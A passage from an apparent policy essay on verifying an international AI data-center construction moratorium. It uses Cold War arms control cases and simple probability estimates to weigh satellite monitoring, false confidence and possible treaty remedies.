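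Nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without the first agreements. Reagan and Gorbachev might have accepted inspectors in 1987 anyway, or relations might have been so much worse that they never got the chance. But the record weighs against the stronger claims that weak first agreements make stricter ones impossible, or that they lead to stricter ones on the promised schedule.

The better reason to expect a stricter second agreement may be that the first is burdensome. The 1963 treaty was easy to tolerate because both sides could keep testing underground, and decades passed without a complete ban. A full construction moratorium would be much harder on companies and governments. They would have a reason to accept inspectors if that allowed them to build again, but also a reason to abandon the moratorium, as the Soviet government abandoned the test moratorium in 1961.

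### Faster technology and private owners

The nuclear agreements were still worth repairing when politics improved, partly because what they limited changed slowly. A 150-kiloton explosion had the same power in 1990 as in 1974, but a gigawatt of data center capacity provides more computing each year. If computing per megawatt kept rising at the 1.65-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site, a site at the cap would have more than seven times as much computing after four years. At that rate, after 16 years the cap would allow too much computing to be worth repairing.

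Daley therefore thinks work on AI verification can't take decades the way the seismologists' work did. He suggests short rounds of testing that governments can revise as they go, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. An agreement could do something similar by requiring the parties to reset the power cap every year and letting the cap expire if they failed. That would keep the cap from becoming meaningless while still in force, but it would also give opponents a yearly chance to end it.

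Ownership is the other large difference. Governments owned the missiles and the test sites, so Nixon and Brezhnev could promise to observe the 1972 limits from the day they signed, before either agreement legally took effect. Companies own most of the large American data centers. A president would need legal authority to stop their construction, and the companies could sue, lobby Congress or ask for compensation. Daley adds that AI companies, cloud providers and chipmakers, each with its own secrets and incentives, would carry out much of any agreement.

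Private owners could push for or against inspections. A company whose sites were all below a power cap might defend the cap as sufficient, because inspections would only add costs and put its trade secrets at risk. A company with an idle, half-built campus might accept almost any inspection that let it finish building. Nuclear weapons builders never faced that choice, because the 1972 freeze let them complete every launcher they had started.

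## When a clean satellite record gives false confidence

A year into a construction moratorium, American satellites might have found no new data centers in China, and Chinese satellites none in the United States. Both governments would probably announce that the agreement was working. They could be wrong because the satellites had missed a covert site. They could also be wrong even if both had complied, because AI might have become more dangerous inside the data centers that the moratorium allowed.

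False confidence means believing there is more compliance, or more safety, than the evidence supports. Better satellites would reduce the risk of missing a violation, but they wouldn't help a government that mistakes compliance for safety, because in that case there is no violation to find.

### How much a clean record lowers the odds

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is running a covert project, and that satellites would catch such a project 95 percent of the time. In 1,000 cases like this, 100 rivals would have a project and the satellites would miss 5 of them. The other 900 rivals would also have clean records. So 5 of the 905 clean records, or about 0.6 percent, would belong to rivals with a covert project.

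Now suppose the rival spreads the work over many small sites, so satellites would catch it only 20 percent of the time. They would miss 80 of the 100 projects, and there would be a hidden project behind 80 of the 980 clean records. That is about 8 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent chance before anyone looked.

If *p* is the chance of a covert project before the search and *d* is the chance that satellites would catch it, the chance that one exists despite a clean record is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

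| Chance that satellites would catch the project | Remaining chance, starting from 10% | Remaining chance, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2% |

This calculation leaves out false alarms, in which analysts mistake an innocent building for a violation. Including them would slightly raise the chances that a rival with a clean record is cheating, because fewer honest rivals would have clean records.

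If a government believes its satellites would catch 95 percent of projects when the true figure is 20 percent, it will underestimate the danger by a factor of about 15. The measured errors of satellite estimates don't settle which figure is right, because they come mostly from sites that nobody was hiding.

The rival also chooses how to hide. Suppose analysts consider a single large covert site and a scattered project equally likely, with the same detection rates as above. After a clean record, the chance of cheating is 4.5 percent, and about 94 percent of that chance comes from scattered projects, because the search mainly rules out cheating that is easy to find.

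More years of clean images may not help much either, because a disguise that works in the first year will probably work in the fifth. In that case, the chance that there is a hidden project falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent after the first clean year and stays there. Five clean years would lower it to 3.5 percent if the satellites had an independent 20 percent chance of catching the project each year.

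Mistaking compliance for safety is a separate problem. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival obeys every rule and still trains the model the agreement was meant to prevent, perhaps by refitting old data halls. A president could correctly report a 0.6 percent chance of cheating even though the chance of that model appearing was still around 10 percent.

### Who decides what is adequate

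Governments have to decide how much remaining doubt they can accept. Verification is adequate if it catches a significant violation in time to respond. The American negotiator Paul Nitze's version of that standard from the 1980s also requires the response to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*).

The last part of Nitze's standard is hard to meet for AI. A government that plans to respond to a covert site by building again may need 18 to 30 months to get a new data center running. Spotting the covert site a few months before it opens would then be too late, unless the government had half-built halls it could finish quickly. The Deep Cuts Commission, which studies nuclear arms control, considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification systems.

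Governments can also disagree about how large a violation must be to count as significant. A government that thinks a short lead in AI could be permanent may find an 8 percent chance of a covert project intolerable, while one that expects the competition to continue for decades may easily accept the same risk.

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) found that this kind of judgment largely decided whether governments agreed on verification. They reached agreement when the important players, at home and abroad, wanted the accord and thought workable verification wouldn't be too burdensome. Players who didn't want significant arms control used the real difficulties of verification to block or limit an accord.

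One of her examples, as Daley describes it, was the claim that a tester could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. The effect was real. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheater would have ideal rock and flawless construction, while supporters stressed how hard this would be to do and what would happen to a government caught doing it.

Governments can also use verification as an excuse to reject limits on weapons. Michael Gleason, of the Aerospace Corporation's space policy center, writes that the Reagan administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons mainly because they might have restricted its planned missile defenses in space, but blamed verification because it didn't want to publicize that reason. Senators' standards can also change with the president. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a Washington Post report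 that many Republican senators judged New START by a markedly different standard from the one they had applied to George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty.

AMC Insights (2026), which scores the verification provisions of arms control treaties, offers similar evidence. It gives START I 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82, and attributes outliers such as the convention more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons.

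The technical work is still useful despite Gallagher's finding. As Daley points out, instruments have detection limits and false alarms have measurable rates, so the evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, and politicians choose within it. For an AI agreement, they could use a blind search to learn whether the satellites' detection rate was closer to 20 or 95 percent, but they would still have to judge whether 8 percent was too much.

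### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983, an American satellite spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defense. This one was about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

Construction had begun around 1979, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). For about four years, then, the American record wrongly showed no violation involving such radars, even though the structure was ten stories tall. An earlier article, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, attributes the delay in detection to cloud and the long Arctic night. Satellites photograph far more ground today, so they would be less likely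 to miss something that size for so long. But a four-year delay would be twice as long as the illustrative moratorium.

The Soviet Union took another six years to admit the violation. Soviet officials claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. In December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded in an internal note that the radar violated the treaty (Hoffman 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). In September 1987, members of Congress visited the site with a group that took over 1,000 photographs. In November, senior Soviet officials were still discussing what to ask for in return for giving up the radar. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989.

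American pressure probably mattered more than the photographs. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and Washington had demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar before the two countries could conclude one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

By Nitze's standard, the satellites did fairly well. They detected the radar years before it could have worked, and it never went into operation. It was also less threatening than many American officials feared. An internal CIA report from June 1986 concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that its builders chose an inland site to be near transportation and save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) cites two former Soviet experts who give much the same explanation. So this flagrant violation added little danger. A rival can also become much more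 dangerous without violating an agreement.

The lesson of Krasnoyarsk for a remote-only agreement is that a government can see a violation clearly and still spend years arguing about it. The Soviet excuse was about the radar's purpose, which photographs couldn't settle. A moratorium on every large data center would leave less room for such excuses, although the accused government could still say the building was a warehouse. Krasnoyarsk is weak evidence about covert sites, because the Soviets built the radar in the open.

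### A treaty with nothing behind it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the better-known warning. Britain's draft included on-site verification, but the American and Soviet governments removed it from the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. The program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of which belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

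Satellites couldn't have exposed most of this. Fermenters stand indoors and, as Daley notes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The chance of detecting such activity from orbit is close to that in the top row of the table, where a clean record leaves the odds unchanged.

The clearest public clue was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, while the American government correctly suspected a weapons facility. Yet some serious experts overestimated Soviet compliance. In September 1988, the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* called the evidence for this and other American charges "largely discredited".

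The program came to light because Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Western experts visited some facilities in January 1991 and left even more suspicious, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992 and promised to end it. Talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg reported that three of them remained closed to outsiders as of 2014. Defectors and visitors established that there had been a violation, but other governments still couldn't make sure it had stopped.

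The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent for a construction moratorium than critics sometimes suppose, because it banned work that is nearly invisible from outside. It is closer to a promise not to train certain AI models than to a promise not to build gigawatt sites. The harm done by the false confidence is also hard to judge. The American government kept accusing Moscow of violations throughout the 1980s, so it wasn't fully reassured, and it had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before it had a treaty to rely on.

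False confidence could do more harm under an AI moratorium, because each side would give up construction on the assumption that the other had stopped.

### Misjudging a rival without an agreement

Supporters of a remote-only agreement can reply that governments misjudge each other without agreements too. In 1985 the Pentagon published a drawing of a domed building firing a laser into the sky at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range, and claimed that the Soviets had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites. In February 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, proposed letting Americans visit the site. The Central Committee refused, after its staff warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was.

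American scientists finally got inside in July 1989. Hoffman reports that the lasers were the kind a company could buy in the West, and that the only "computer" was a set of transistor boards wired together. The Soviet government had let an alarming claim stand for years to avoid embarrassment. A government whose AI data center is half empty or full of poor chips might do the same.

The fair comparison is between what leaders would believe with an agreement and what they would believe without one, and even crude monitoring may do well by that standard. But an agreement also gives leaders a reason to relax, and perhaps to stop funding safety research or backup plans. Overestimating a rival leads to waste and a faster race, but leaders who underestimate one could discover a finished system with no time to respond.

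Supporters also point out that opponents can treat any remaining doubt as disqualifying. In 1985 the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviets of 14 violations, some more certain than others, yet Kenneth Adelman, the head of its arms control agency, said that "our security has not yet suffered" because of them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued instead that violations had often been militarily significant, and that it had been a mistake to expect satisfactory answers from the commission set up to hear complaints. The Krasnoyarsk case supports the point about the commission better than the point about military significance.

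*Verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that both enthusiasts and alarmists distorted the debate. Enthusiasts claimed that satellites could read license plates, and alarmists invented bizarre schemes for evading every sensor.

Asking for numbers in advance could help separate honest doubts from excuses. A critic could say what detection rate would be good enough for a site of a given size. If no rate would satisfy them, their objection isn't really about satellites. A supporter should likewise be able to say what result in a blind search would persuade them to drop the agreement.

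### Remedies and what they cost

An expiry date mainly guards against mistaking compliance for safety, because leaders must decide whether the limit still does any good before they renew it. It does little about missed violations unless renewal also requires a new estimate of what satellites would detect, since old estimates go out of date. According to an NRO history, the verification measures of 1972 rested largely on experience from the late 1960s and covered weapons from the middle of that decade. A drawback of an expiry date is that companies could prepare for it by stockpiling chips and clearing land, then build very quickly once the limit ended. The parties might also let the limit lapse without a replacement, as happened with SALT I.

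A power cap that falls on a fixed schedule addresses the same error more directly. Unlike a cap that the parties reset every year, it gets tighter unless they agree to stop it. However, operators would have to pay to dismantle equipment, and negotiators would have to guess years ahead how fast chips and algorithms will improve. A lower cap also makes missed violations more likely, because a forbidden 400-megawatt site is easier to disguise than a gigawatt one, and an error in estimating its power is more likely to matter.

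Cooperative measures reduce missed violations at declared sites. If operators leave substations and cooling equipment uncovered, analysts can measure capacity better and notice additions sooner. These measures help less with covert sites, whose owners won't follow the rules, although an analyst who knows what a compliant data center looks like may spot an unusual one more easily. Builders would lose some design freedom, and governments would worry about giving an enemy a better list of targets. Excellent information about 50 declared sites could also make leaders think they know about the undeclared ones.

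A duty to explain ambiguous sites would help with both missed violations and false alarms only if false explanations were hard to give. In 1988, Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's arms control expert, was still telling reporters that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked "space objects". Two years later he received his government's written reply to the charge that it had a biological weapons program. According to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, he told the official who delivered the reply that he knew none of it was true.

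An AI agreement could therefore ask for evidence and set a default, as in this illustrative clause:

> A party shall answer a question about a building within 60 days, with evidence that the other party can check. If it does not, the building counts as a data center.

The evidence could be photographs of the interior, or a visit if the owner preferred. This would keep one side from prolonging a dispute for six years merely by repeating its story. Secret military buildings that aren't data centers pose a difficulty, because their owners would have to reveal something or accept blame for a violation they hadn't committed. Negotiators would probably limit the number of questions each year so that neither side could use them for general spying.

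Publishing a statement of what the agreement doesn't verify is the cheapest remedy, and it works against both errors. Supporters of the Bush administration's proposals for a ban on producing nuclear explosive material, which had no verification system, made a similar argument. In their view, admitting what nobody could check avoided a false sense of security and still established a norm, according to New Paradigms Forum. For a moratorium, the two governments might attach something like this to every announcement of compliance:

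> Our satellites found no new site above 100 megawatts. In tests, they found nine in ten sites of that size. The satellites cannot show which chips existing sites contain, whether those sites are working together, or what models anyone is training.

Politicians who had just signed an agreement wouldn't want to read out such a frank statement, and opponents would quote it constantly. Too much detail would also help a cheater choose the size and design of a covert site. For sensitive tests, Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel keep the methods secret and release only the conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Even a frank statement may not change many minds, because SIPRI observes that people and states tend to use evidence to reinforce what they already believe.

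Finally, the parties could commit to testing inspection methods while the moratorium is in force. Brookings wants American states to use their own data center moratoriums to gather information, and the MIRI draft's staged path includes tests of ways to verify how chips are used. Such tests would reduce missed violations later. They would also help governments avoid mistaking compliance for safety, because only tools inside a data center can show what its chips are doing.

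Two Soviet experiments suggest how to limit the secrets that on-site monitoring exposes. In July 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, began setting up seismic monitors near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet military strongly objected, so the agreement required the monitors to be switched off if testing resumed. In July 1989 American scientists took radiation detectors aboard a Soviet cruiser to test whether they could detect a nuclear warhead on a missile. The Soviets feared that the visitors would learn too much about the warhead's design and rehearsed the visit for weeks.

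If the two governments tested power meters in each other's data centers, following the 1988 nuclear experiment, the host could likewise disconnect them before returning to sensitive work. The host would still reveal something about its building and equipment, and the experts might need months to prepare. The commitment should include a date for the first test, perhaps six months after signature. Without a date, a government that didn't want inspectors could prolong the preparations until the moratorium ran out.
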